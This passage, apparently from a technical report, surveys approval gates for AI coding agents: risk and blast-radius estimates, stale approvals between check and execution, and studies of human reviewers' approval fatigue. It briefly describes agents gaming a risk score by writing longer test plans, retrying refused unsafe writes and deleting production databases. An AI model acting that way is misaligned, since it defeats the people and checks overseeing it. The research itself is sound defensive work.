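The proof resembles the earlier argument about two system states that produce the same approval request, except that the reviewer now also sees the graph. A larger model or more training data can bring the error closer to the floor but not below it. Going lower requires more information about the system, such as the results of the delivery program's tests.

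A graph-based prediction can give each component a probability of being affected, whereas reachability only labels it as affected or safe.

### When a check is worth its cost

A probability allows an engineer or a program to choose the response that should take the least work overall for each component. Su and colleagues consider three responses. The agent can leave the component alone, check whether it would break, or update it in advance to work with the change. They call this update a migration, although it adapts a program instead of moving stored data.

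Let β be the probability that the component breaks. The rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer and that the agent migrates the component if the check finds a problem.

- Leaving it alone has an expected cost of β × damage.
- Migrating it costs the same whether or not it would have broken.
- Checking first has an expected cost of check + β × migration.

Suppose a migration costs 1, a broken component costs 10 and a check costs 0.3.

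| β | Leave alone | Migrate | Check first | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 | Migrate |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Check first |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | Leave alone |

At β = 0.9, the agent will almost certainly have to migrate the component anyway, so a check would mostly waste 0.3. At 0.2, a check usually avoids a migration. At 0.02, the expected damage is less than the 0.3 for the check. With these values, checking is the best choice for any β between 1/30 (about 0.03) and 0.7.

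Reachability gives every component a β of 0 or 1, so under this rule the agent would never run a check. In the shop example, it would migrate `accounts` and `website` unnecessarily and leave `reminders` to break.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the model gives a component a β of 0.02 when the true value is 0.2, the agent leaves it alone at an expected cost of 2, when a check would have reduced this to 0.5. Su and colleagues saw signs of this problem in 40 simulated tasks. They scored each plan out of 1, deducting 0.25 for each broken service, 0.05 for the change itself, 0.05 for each migration, and a set amount for each check. Plans based on the model's probabilities scored 0.757, compared with 0.685 for reachability. But checking every component scored 0.826 when the deduction per check was 0.01, and 0.780 when it was 0.02. An agent with accurate probabilities should have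 done at least as well, because it could also have checked every component.

When checks are quick and easy to run, an engineer should run them all. Prediction is more useful when a check takes hours, disturbs other users or involves another company's program.

### Meta's risk scores for code changes

Meta estimates the probability that a code change will cause a serious incident, without predicting which components will fail. It can then hold back the riskiest changes at sensitive times, such as weekends or the Black Friday sales. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. The table shows what share of those incidents came from changes each model would have held back.

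| Share of changes held back | Chosen at random | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model is clearly better than chance, but most of the changes it holds back are harmless. The 10% it rated riskiest included about 18,100 changes, of which 129 caused incidents, so Meta would have delayed about 140 changes for every incident caught. A delay also does not prevent an incident by itself. If a developer releases the same code on Monday, the fault is still there, although more engineers are available to deal with it.

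The scores have improved since then. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Meta also lets changes written by AI go into the code without a person's approval if their risk score is low enough and they pass several other checks. The limit is the safest 50% of changes for trusted automated sources and the safest 20% for most others.

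Meta's automated process, which also handles some changes written by people, has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. The lower rate is good evidence that the process selects safe changes, but it does not show how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented among those changes, because the process sends difficult ones to people.

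A score also does not show a reviewer where to look. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) therefore highlighted the two passages in each change that the model had weighted most heavily. In tests on changes that had caused outages, these passages covered the faulty lines 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines on average.

Meta's models mainly used information about the change and its history. The logistic regression used factors such as the number of files changed, earlier incidents in the same files and the author's experience. The language model took the title, the test plan and the code as input. None of these inputs shows how busy production is or how much data it holds, so the models could not account for whether a database query like the one that took down MIT Learn would run on a small table or a huge one.

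Most of the evidence is also about code, while agents often change settings. Configuration changes are another major cause of incidents at Meta, but the company's models for predicting their risk were at an earlier stage of development (Meta, 2025).

### Whether a gate can rely on a prediction

In the OpenAI forum thread *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, a developer objected to using blast-radius estimates for approval at all, because the radius "is a prediction made by the same system you're gating". An agent that misunderstands an action will probably also misjudge the damage, so its estimate will be low when the reviewer most needs a warning. The PocketOS agent's guess about staging is an example.

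The developer proposed fixed rules instead. A program would always block certain verbs, such as "delete" and "send", and require approval for any action that affects shared systems. Engineers would also limit the blast radius in advance by giving the agent credentials that cannot reach production.

Limited credentials are the strongest part of this proposal, because they work even if every prediction is wrong. The rules about verbs and targets are less dependable. The command `prisma migrate diff` has a harmless verb but wiped two live databases. The target may also be unclear until the action runs, as it was when an agent deleted 87 production tables. Many agents also need some access to production, so somebody still has to decide which permitted actions to examine closely.

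The main reply to the objection is that the estimate need not come from the agent. Tiwari and colleagues compute it from the code's dependencies and use no model in their approval step. Meta's risk model is separate from the agents that write the code. In the main experiment by Su and colleagues, however, the same trained model predicts the damage and carries out the task, so the objection would apply in full if a reviewer relied on its prediction.

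A separate estimate can still depend on information that the agent supplies. Liu and colleagues show a warning from Meta's review tool about a test plan that was only two characters long. An agent could write a longer plan and perhaps receive a lower risk score without making the change safer.

Engineers can also check estimates against what later happened, which they cannot do with an agent's assurance about a single action. At Meta, experts identify the change behind each serious incident, so the company can measure how often its scores were right. Three problems make this harder elsewhere.

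- A blocked action has no outcome. If a gate stops every action with a high score, nobody learns which of them were harmless, unless engineers rehearse some of them on a copy.
- Serious incidents are rare. A team that makes 500 changes a month, with the same incident rate as in Meta's test, would have about ten incidents a year, too few to measure a model's accuracy well.
- A team may measure the score instead of the harm. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 high-risk changes at Meta. Assigning an extra reviewer and warning the author increased the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%. That threshold is part of the risk score itself, so the result does not establish that the extra review prevented incidents.

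The consequences of a wrong estimate also depend on how the gate uses it. If the estimate can only add scrutiny, one that is too low still leaves in place whatever review the fixed rules require. For example, deleting a production volume would need approval whatever the estimate, and a high estimate could also send a harmless-looking permission change to a specialist. If a low estimate can remove human review, as at Meta, an error can let a harmful change through, so the other checks have to be able to catch it.

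## When the system changes between approval and execution

Previews, rehearsals and blast-radius estimates describe the system at the moment somebody computed them. If the approver answers hours later, the action may run in a different state. Suppose an agent wants to clear unverified accounts from an online shop's customer table:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE verified = false;
```

1. At 10:00 the agent previews the statement by running it in a transaction and undoing it. The database reports 40 rows, all of them old test accounts, and the agent puts this number in the approval request.
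2. At 12:30 a colleague imports 3,960 customers from a shop that the company has just bought. They have not yet confirmed their email addresses, so the import script sets `verified` to false for all of them.
3. At 14:00 the approver comes out of a meeting, reads "40 rows" and approves.
4. At 14:01 the statement deletes 4,000 rows.

The preview was correct, and the agent ran exactly the statement shown in it. But the approver judged F(action, state at 10:00), and the database carried out F(action, state at 14:01). Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A system checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after it has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes this definition from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger. An attacker can cause the change deliberately, or a colleague can cause it by doing ordinary work.

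Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 multi-step agent tasks, such as managing emails and bank accounts. In 56 of them, an early step read something that could change before a later step relied on it. This count doesn't measure how often things go wrong, and the gap between two such steps averaged only 1.7 seconds in their timing test. Waiting for a person's approval can lengthen the gap to hours or days. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change between a browser agent's choice of a button and its click. Research on the problem in agents is still thin. A 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on it.

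### Refusing a stale plan

Terraform can save a plan and will not apply it if the recorded state has changed since. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains the check. Every snapshot of the state file has a serial number, which rises with each new snapshot, and a lineage, which identifies the series of snapshots it belongs to. The saved plan contains both values. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares them with those of the latest snapshot and stops if either differs.

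This detects every change that Terraform has recorded since it made the plan. It misses changes made outside Terraform, such as an engineer enlarging a server by hand, because they do not create a new snapshot. It also blocks plans because of irrelevant changes. If a web server and a database share a state file, a change to the server makes a saved plan for the database stale. Terraform does not list what changed, so the user has to make a new plan and compare its text with the old one, as a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests.

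An agent can do something similar in a database by saving the list of rows that the preview matched:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE id IN (1017, 1023, ...) AND verified = false;
```

This statement does not affect the imported customers when the brackets contain the 40 account numbers from 10:00. The second condition excludes anyone on the list who confirmed an address at noon.

### Version numbers

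Many systems store a version number with each object and raise it whenever the object changes. A program that read version 17 of an order can make its write depend on that number:

```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE id = 123 AND version = 17;
```

If somebody has changed the order since then, its version is 18, so no row matches and the database changes nothing. Web services and Kubernetes offer equivalent checks.

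A version number tracks changes only to its own object. In the customer example, the 40 test accounts still had their old versions at 14:01, and the damage came from rows added after 10:00. A single counter for the whole table would have detected the import, but it would also have blocked the deletion if even one new customer had signed up.

The version number should come from the software that read the object, because a model may copy it wrongly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models and replayed them on a PostgreSQL database that changed in the meantime. When the check used the version the model had written down, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. For Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, the rate was 14.7%. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version,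 so the database accepted the write. When the software stored the version itself, there were no unsafe writes.

### Why strict checks keep refusing on a busy system

Many system changes do not affect whether a pending action is still justified. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer corrects her name or the company lowers the limit to £90, but not if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. All four changes raise a version number. In the paper's tests, a rule that restarted the agent's planning after any version change also restarted it in every case where the change was harmless.

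Zheng and colleagues measured how often this caution blocks safe writes. They wrote 16 operations for PostgreSQL, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed the data just before each write. With no check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. A global counter, a version check and a check of stated conditions each prevented all of these unsafe writes, but some blocked far more safe writes than others. The last column gives results from a separate test in which sixteen programs changed the data at once and 70% of the changes were harmless.

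| Check | Refuses after | Harmless changes that led to refusal | Attempts completed safely on the busy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global counter | Any change | 100% | 3.5% |
| Version number | A change to the object | 80% | 33.5% |
| Stated conditions | A change that makes a condition false | 0% | 77.8% |

In that test the agents paused for 0.3 seconds before acting. An approval that takes hours leaves far more time for changes. If changes arrive independently at an average rate λ, the probability that none arrives during a wait of length *T* is

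P(no change) = e^(−λ*T*)

Suppose a table changes once an hour on average and approvals take four hours. A strict check, which rejects an approved action if the table has changed at all, then lets through e^(−4), or about 1.8% of approved actions, so an agent would need about 55 approvals for one success. If only one change in twenty matters and the check ignores the others, 82% pass. If approvals take five minutes instead of four hours, even the strict check lets through 92%.

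Each refusal produces another approval request, which adds to approval fatigue. The agent may also try again. In Zheng and colleagues' study, models retried the unsafe write after a justified refusal in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. This fell to 1.6% when the message gave the failed condition and its current value.

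### Tying approval to a digest

A digest is a short code that a program computes from a text or file, and even a one-character edit produces a different code. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, uses digests to tie an approval to one exact action. The agent writes out the whole action, including its targets, values, timing and preconditions. The approval contains the digest of that description, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that works only once. Before running the action, the program computes the digest again and stops if it differs from the one in the approval.

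This detects any edit to the action after approval, such as an added recipient or a changed score in a list of grades, and the random number prevents a second use. But it does not detect a change in the system unless the description includes the relevant state. The text of the `DELETE` statement was the same at 10:00 and 14:01, so its digest would have matched. A digest that also covered the numbers of the matching rows would not have matched, provided the program looked up those rows again before the deletion. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that stores a call during the wait and resumes it with "no parameter drift". This protects the parameters, but the system state can still change.

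Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, also tie approvals to the system state. In their example, an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid, and the company then blocks the vendor. The request is unchanged, but their program, EffectMatch, rejects the approval because it belongs to an earlier state. When they removed the single-use rule, a replayed approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. When they instead removed the fresh final check, all 20 runs went ahead even though somebody had widened the database permissions after the first check.

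A digest of a request cannot cover effects that the request does not mention. If marking the invoice as paid can also make the database create a notification, the digest is the same whether or not the notification is created. EffectMatch therefore holds the transaction open and compares the actual changes with the approved ones before committing the transaction.

### Rechecking stated conditions

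The approver of the customer deletion relied mainly on one fact, the number 40. The agent can state it as a condition and test it as part of the action:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE verified = false;
-- 40 rows approved, 4,000 deleted: undo
ROLLBACK;
```

If the count had been 40, the program would have ended with a commit instead. This check doesn't detect new orders, changed addresses or any other changes that don't affect the count. It would also find no change on a day when five people confirmed their addresses and five others signed up without confirming theirs, because the count would still be 40.

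The check should be part of the write. Zheng and colleagues also tried checking first and writing in a separate step. When they forced a change into the short gap between the two, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. With randomly timed changes, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe, so a separate check is still much better than none.

Conditions protect only against hazards that someone thought to include. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as a worker quota that ran out, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the object itself. A system can use both checks, but it will refuse more actions.

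Facts stored outside the record being changed need extra care. Lyu and colleagues changed the refund policy after the agent's check but before the refund. A check on the order alone let the refund through in all 100 repetitions, while a check on both the order and the policy stopped it every time. Zheng and colleagues found that even a condition covering another table can fail if a second program is writing to that table at the same time. In their test, a deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds.

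### Testing an action's assumptions automatically

Writing conditions by hand is slow, but a program can derive some of them from the action. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo et al., 2026) does this for coding agents. If an agent proposes `python reproduce.py`, StateMirror infers that the file must exist in the current folder and that the modules it imports must be available. It then checks these assumptions against the live workspace without running the command. If an assumption is false, StateMirror returns a warning that identifies the mismatch. If it cannot determine whether an assumption holds, it allows the action.

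The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. In 1,401 of them, people had confirmed a false assumption. StateMirror found 72.2% of these, and 94.0% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 was 0.817, compared with 0.604 for the best of three language models that judged the same actions from a summary of the workspace. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and the best language model took almost 18 seconds.

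A comparison version listed the assumptions but treated them all as false without checking the workspace. It flagged 98% of the faulty actions, but also 90% of those whose assumptions were true. Distinguishing the two groups depended on checking the system's state.

In live use, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings. An immediate failure confirmed 46 of them. In a separate test on 79 tasks, blocking the faulty actions cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks either way. Most of the misses in the main test came from assumptions that StateMirror failed to extract, such as those hidden in command options or library calls.

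StateMirror tests whether an action can run, but not whether it will do harm. Such a check would have allowed the deletion at 14:01 because the customer table and its `verified` column still existed.

### Letting approvals expire

An expiry time limits how long the system has to change, but it does not detect changes. Its usefulness also depends on when the clock starts. In the UT Austin slides, an approval lasts 15 minutes from the moment the person gives it. Under that rule alone, the 14:00 approval was still valid at 14:01, although the preview behind it was four hours old. The slides therefore also require rechecking the preconditions. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) counts age from the observation on which the approval rests, which would have exposed the outdated preview.

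One study examined approvals in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. It rechecked approved actions eight simulation steps after they were first judged acceptable. By then, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable, depending on the system. A single time limit on approvals would therefore be too long for some systems and needlessly short for others.

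Shraga and colleagues instead estimate a separate lifetime for each approval:

lifetime = distance to the limit / recent change per step

Suppose an action is acceptable while a network loses at most 10% of its data packets. If the loss is 6% and has been moving by half a percentage point per step, the approval lasts eight steps. If it has been moving by a full point per step, the approval lasts four. Setting expiry this way reduced the share of approvals that went stale to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the system performed as well as it did with no expiry, while a fixed time limit made it perform noticeably worse. The researchers measured this trade-off in only one of the five systems.

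The estimate depends on the near future resembling the recent past. If the number of unverified customers had stayed at 40 all week, the estimate would have given the approval a long lifetime just before the import.

### Cryptocurrency wallets

Users of cryptocurrency wallets face the same problem. On networks such as Ethereum, a contract is a program with its own stored data that runs when someone sends it a transaction. Many wallets simulate a transaction before the user signs it and show the expected change in her balance. The signature then fixes the transaction's parameters, much as a digest does. But other people's transactions may run first, so the contract's state can differ from the simulated state.

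Suppose a user wants to exchange currency for tokens, and the simulation shows that she will receive 100. If another large purchase goes through first, the price rises and she may receive only 92. Exchange contracts commonly let her include a minimum amount and a deadline in the transaction. If she sets a minimum of 98, the contract checks the amount when it runs and cancels the exchange if she would receive less, although she still pays the network fee. A minimum of 99.9 would protect her better, but the exchange could fail repeatedly in a busy market. A minimum does not protect her against changes that do not affect the amount she receives, such as a new rule in the contract about later transfers.

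### When the agent does not know whether the action ran

When a request is refused or goes unanswered, the agent has to decide what to do next. If a service's reply to a refund request gets lost, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) examines how a tool's interface can prevent such duplicates.

The tool can let the agent check whether the refund went through, or it can make retrying safe either way. For a safe retry, the agent sends the same identifier with both attempts, so the service recognises the repeat and does not pay again.

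Wang tested such effect-aware interfaces in experiments that varied only the interface and kept the task, starting state, fault and model the same. The stronger interface detected repeated requests and made writes depend on the current data and permissions. Across three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, it reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points when replies got lost. It reduced unsafe writes by 50 percentage points when data or permissions changed before the action. In many of those cases, the correct outcome was to do nothing.

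Wang repeated the safety tests on a SQLite database, separately from the runs with the three models. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate effects and three unsafe writes, while the effect-aware ones led to none. These counts are small and come without rates, but they show that the protection also works with a real database. Wang caused the faults deliberately in all the experiments, so the results do not indicate how often agents encounter them in practice. The protection against duplicates helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than the other two models, which suggests that a model's own cautious behavior can replace part of the interface's protection.

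## What human reviewers catch and miss

A preview or a fresh check can give a reviewer accurate information, but it prevents damage only if the reviewer reads, understands and acts on that information. Most studies of how people handle agents' approval requests date from 2026, and they suggest that reviewers often fail at each of these steps.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

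Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so the two rates come from different people. The drop is a fair measure of fatigue if the vendor placed the swapped prompts at random. Otherwise, some of it may come from testers who clicked quickly from the start and therefore reached 50 prompts. In ordinary use, where most prompts are probably harmless, people reject 3% of Claude Code's prompts. Testers late in a session therefore blocked clearly dangerous commands only slightly more often than users reject prompts in general.

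The experiment is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands even when they could have seen the danger, but weaker evidence of how often developers would do so at work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people are often more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. The testers' skills are also unclear, because Anthropic describes them as paid developers in its chart of the results and as professional testers in its article. Anthropic did not report how often they refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they refused dangerous ones out of good judgement or general caution.

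Anthropic also did not test effects that depend on system state. The danger was visible in the text of the prompt, so a tester with enough knowledge could have refused it after reading it. But a tester could read all of `git reset --hard` and still not know whether running it would erase a day's uncommitted work.

People caught far more in a different setting, a simulated day in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

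Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 requests, seven of which went beyond the task, and every request described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones. The two percentages also measure different things, since a participant who allowed the lounge pass may simply have wanted it.

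### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful developer who rejects those 10 and another 20 that merely look suspicious approves 97% of requests. A careless developer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches an average of only 0.3 dangerous requests. OpenAI's Auto-review, which is an AI model and so not subject to fatigue, approves around 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

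Part of the gap may exist because a developer can reject a plan just to get a simpler one, whereas she usually rejects a command because something is wrong with it. When Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Reviewers can easily see a misunderstanding in a plan but seldom in a single command.

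Plans are also easier to review because they describe a whole piece of work in ordinary language and usually arrive while the developer is still thinking about the task. Permission prompts arrive one after another, often when the developer has turned to something else. These explanations could all be true, and the usage figures do not show how much each contributes. Experts could find out by judging a random sample of approved prompts without being told what the users had decided.

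Independent evidence supports approval fatigue, though much of it is self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people who have stopped reading closely may not realise it. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

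Fatigue also leads people to write rules that remove the prompts. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python`, so they allow any Python script the agent writes. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A tool that learned from a tired developer's clicks would start approving actions she had never examined.

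*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper that models the reviewer as a person who tires, argues that asking for approval too often can reduce safety. For example, suppose an agent takes 60 actions in a session, three of them dangerous. If the reviewer checks all 60 and catches 10% of the dangerous ones, she stops an average of 0.3 dangerous actions per session. If a filter shows her only ten actions, including two of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17% of those because she is less tired, she stops an average of 0.34. The session is slightly safer even though the filter lets one dangerous action run without review.

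### Careful code reviewers who skim requests

Wu and colleagues recruited their 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so how carefully developers review code is a poor predictor of how carefully they review requests.

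Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The share for changes to deployment, infrastructure, databases or production configuration was in between, so at least a fifth of developers often approved these changes without close review, even though the effects of these changes depend most on system state.

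Approving a request without close review can be reasonable, since the action may be familiar and safe. Actions may also be harder to review than code. Wu and colleagues point out that a code change is a finished text that a reviewer can reopen later, while an approval request requires her to predict, in the middle of a task, what will happen.

Developers who inspected diffs of the agent's code reported reviewing four types of action more closely than developers who did not: reading secrets, using personal or confidential data, running destructive commands, and changing infrastructure, databases or production configuration. The differences were moderate. In a randomly chosen pair of one developer from each group, the one who inspected diffs would report closer review about 63% to 66% of the time, counting each tie as half.

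Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

These associations do not establish that inspecting diffs makes people careful or that hearing about incidents makes them careless. The survey recorded self-reported habits at a single point in time, so it cannot show which habit came first. Conscientiousness may lead a developer both to inspect diffs and to read requests, in which case persuading others to open diffs would not change how they treat requests. The researchers also tested 76 combinations of a review practice and an action type, and only six remained significant after correction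 for the number of tests. One of the six was in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

The result about incidents also has several possible explanations. People who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and face more requests. Adjusting for how often and how long each person had used agents barely weakened the association, but the researchers did not measure workload or the number of requests, and either could still explain it. Some developers may also have learned about incidents by causing one with a hasty approval.

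### Attention, expertise and missing information

A reviewer can approve a harmful action because she did not read the request closely, did not understand it, or was not given the fact that mattered. If she would refuse the same request given plenty of time, the problem was attention. If she would still approve it but a specialist would refuse it, the problem was expertise. If even a specialist with unlimited time could not tell that the action was harmful, the request lacked necessary information.

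Anthropic's testers were mostly limited by attention, and perhaps also by expertise. Expertise could have prevented the loss of Wisp's database, since a reviewer familiar with shadow databases could have refused the command. The deletion of the 87 production tables was a problem of missing information, because even Prisma's own developers could not have read the database's address from the command.

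Wu and colleagues recount a 2013 finding by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird that code reviewers struggled most with understanding the change they were reviewing. Reviewers of agents' code have the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 55% had trouble reviewing large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom relied on passing tests as evidence that unfamiliar code was correct.

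In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks and a coding agent to measure how much expertise helps in catching defects. In some tasks the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The programmers found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects. Beginners fixed 17% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

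Programmers were usually confident in code even when they had missed its defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8, so attention probably mattered as well as skill. They were also more alert after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the preceding task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are very small, and the study was about finished code, not requests to act.

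Reviewers cannot overcome missing information through effort or skill. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed use sensible rules of thumb. For example, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 98.1% are more willing to let an agent read than take other actions. But they apply these rules to the wording of the request, so they can mistake a command like `prisma migrate diff` for a read.

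Each limit needs its own remedy.

| Limit | Remedies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Fewer requests, or an automated reviewer for routine ones | A fresh reviewer may not understand the command |
| Expertise | An explanation in plain language, or a specialist or review board | The explanation may leave out the system's state |
| Missing information | A preview, a rehearsal or a lookup of the relevant state | The reviewer may not read or understand the result |

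Fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions. In Yan's study, another group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. This group averaged about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of actions beyond the task that it blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Its members set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the actions beyond the task that they were asked about. The groups differed in more than the number of requests, and Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the cause of the lower blocking rate is uncertain.

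Because reviewers may lack expertise, Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether the action can be undone and how. Alexey Grigorev's agent destroyed his course platform, and AWS deleted the automatic backups too. If the request had said that the backups would be deleted, it could have warned him, provided he had read it.

Better previews and closer reading work best together. Suppose a reviewer reads half of all requests closely, understands 60% of those she reads, and 40% of harmful requests contain enough information to reveal the harm. If these chances are independent, she catches 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12% of harmful actions. Previews that always revealed the harm would raise this to 30%, reading every request closely would raise it to 24%, and doing both would raise it to 60%. In practice the factors affect each other. A count of 48,000 deleted rows is easier to understand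 than the SQL statement behind it, so a good preview also reduces the expertise needed, but a long one may use up the reviewer's attention.

### Whether previews improve decisions

People want previews. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use an agent for five everyday tasks. Trust was lowest when the agent sent an email to a professor, at 3.10 out of 5, and the wish to approve the action first was highest, at 4.65. Students regretted actions taken without a preview even when they rated the outcome a success. This shows a preference for previews, but the students might not have made better decisions with them.

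Wu and colleagues leave it to future research to test their hypothesis that showing reviewers what an action would change will "lead to closer review and better decisions, not only to more confidence".

Earlier work supports the warning about confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies of displays that list the steps an agent has taken. People missed errors with the existing display. A new design helped them find errors faster, but it also made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it put green check marks next to requirements, including some the agent had not met. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes this as a larger gain in confidence than in accuracy. A preview could have the same effect if a reviewer takes a tidy list of changes as proof that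 somebody has checked them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the hypothesis. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

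Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact parameters. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps in one statement about the action's consequence.

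| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| With consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy better with the fuller displays, unlike in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. People with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

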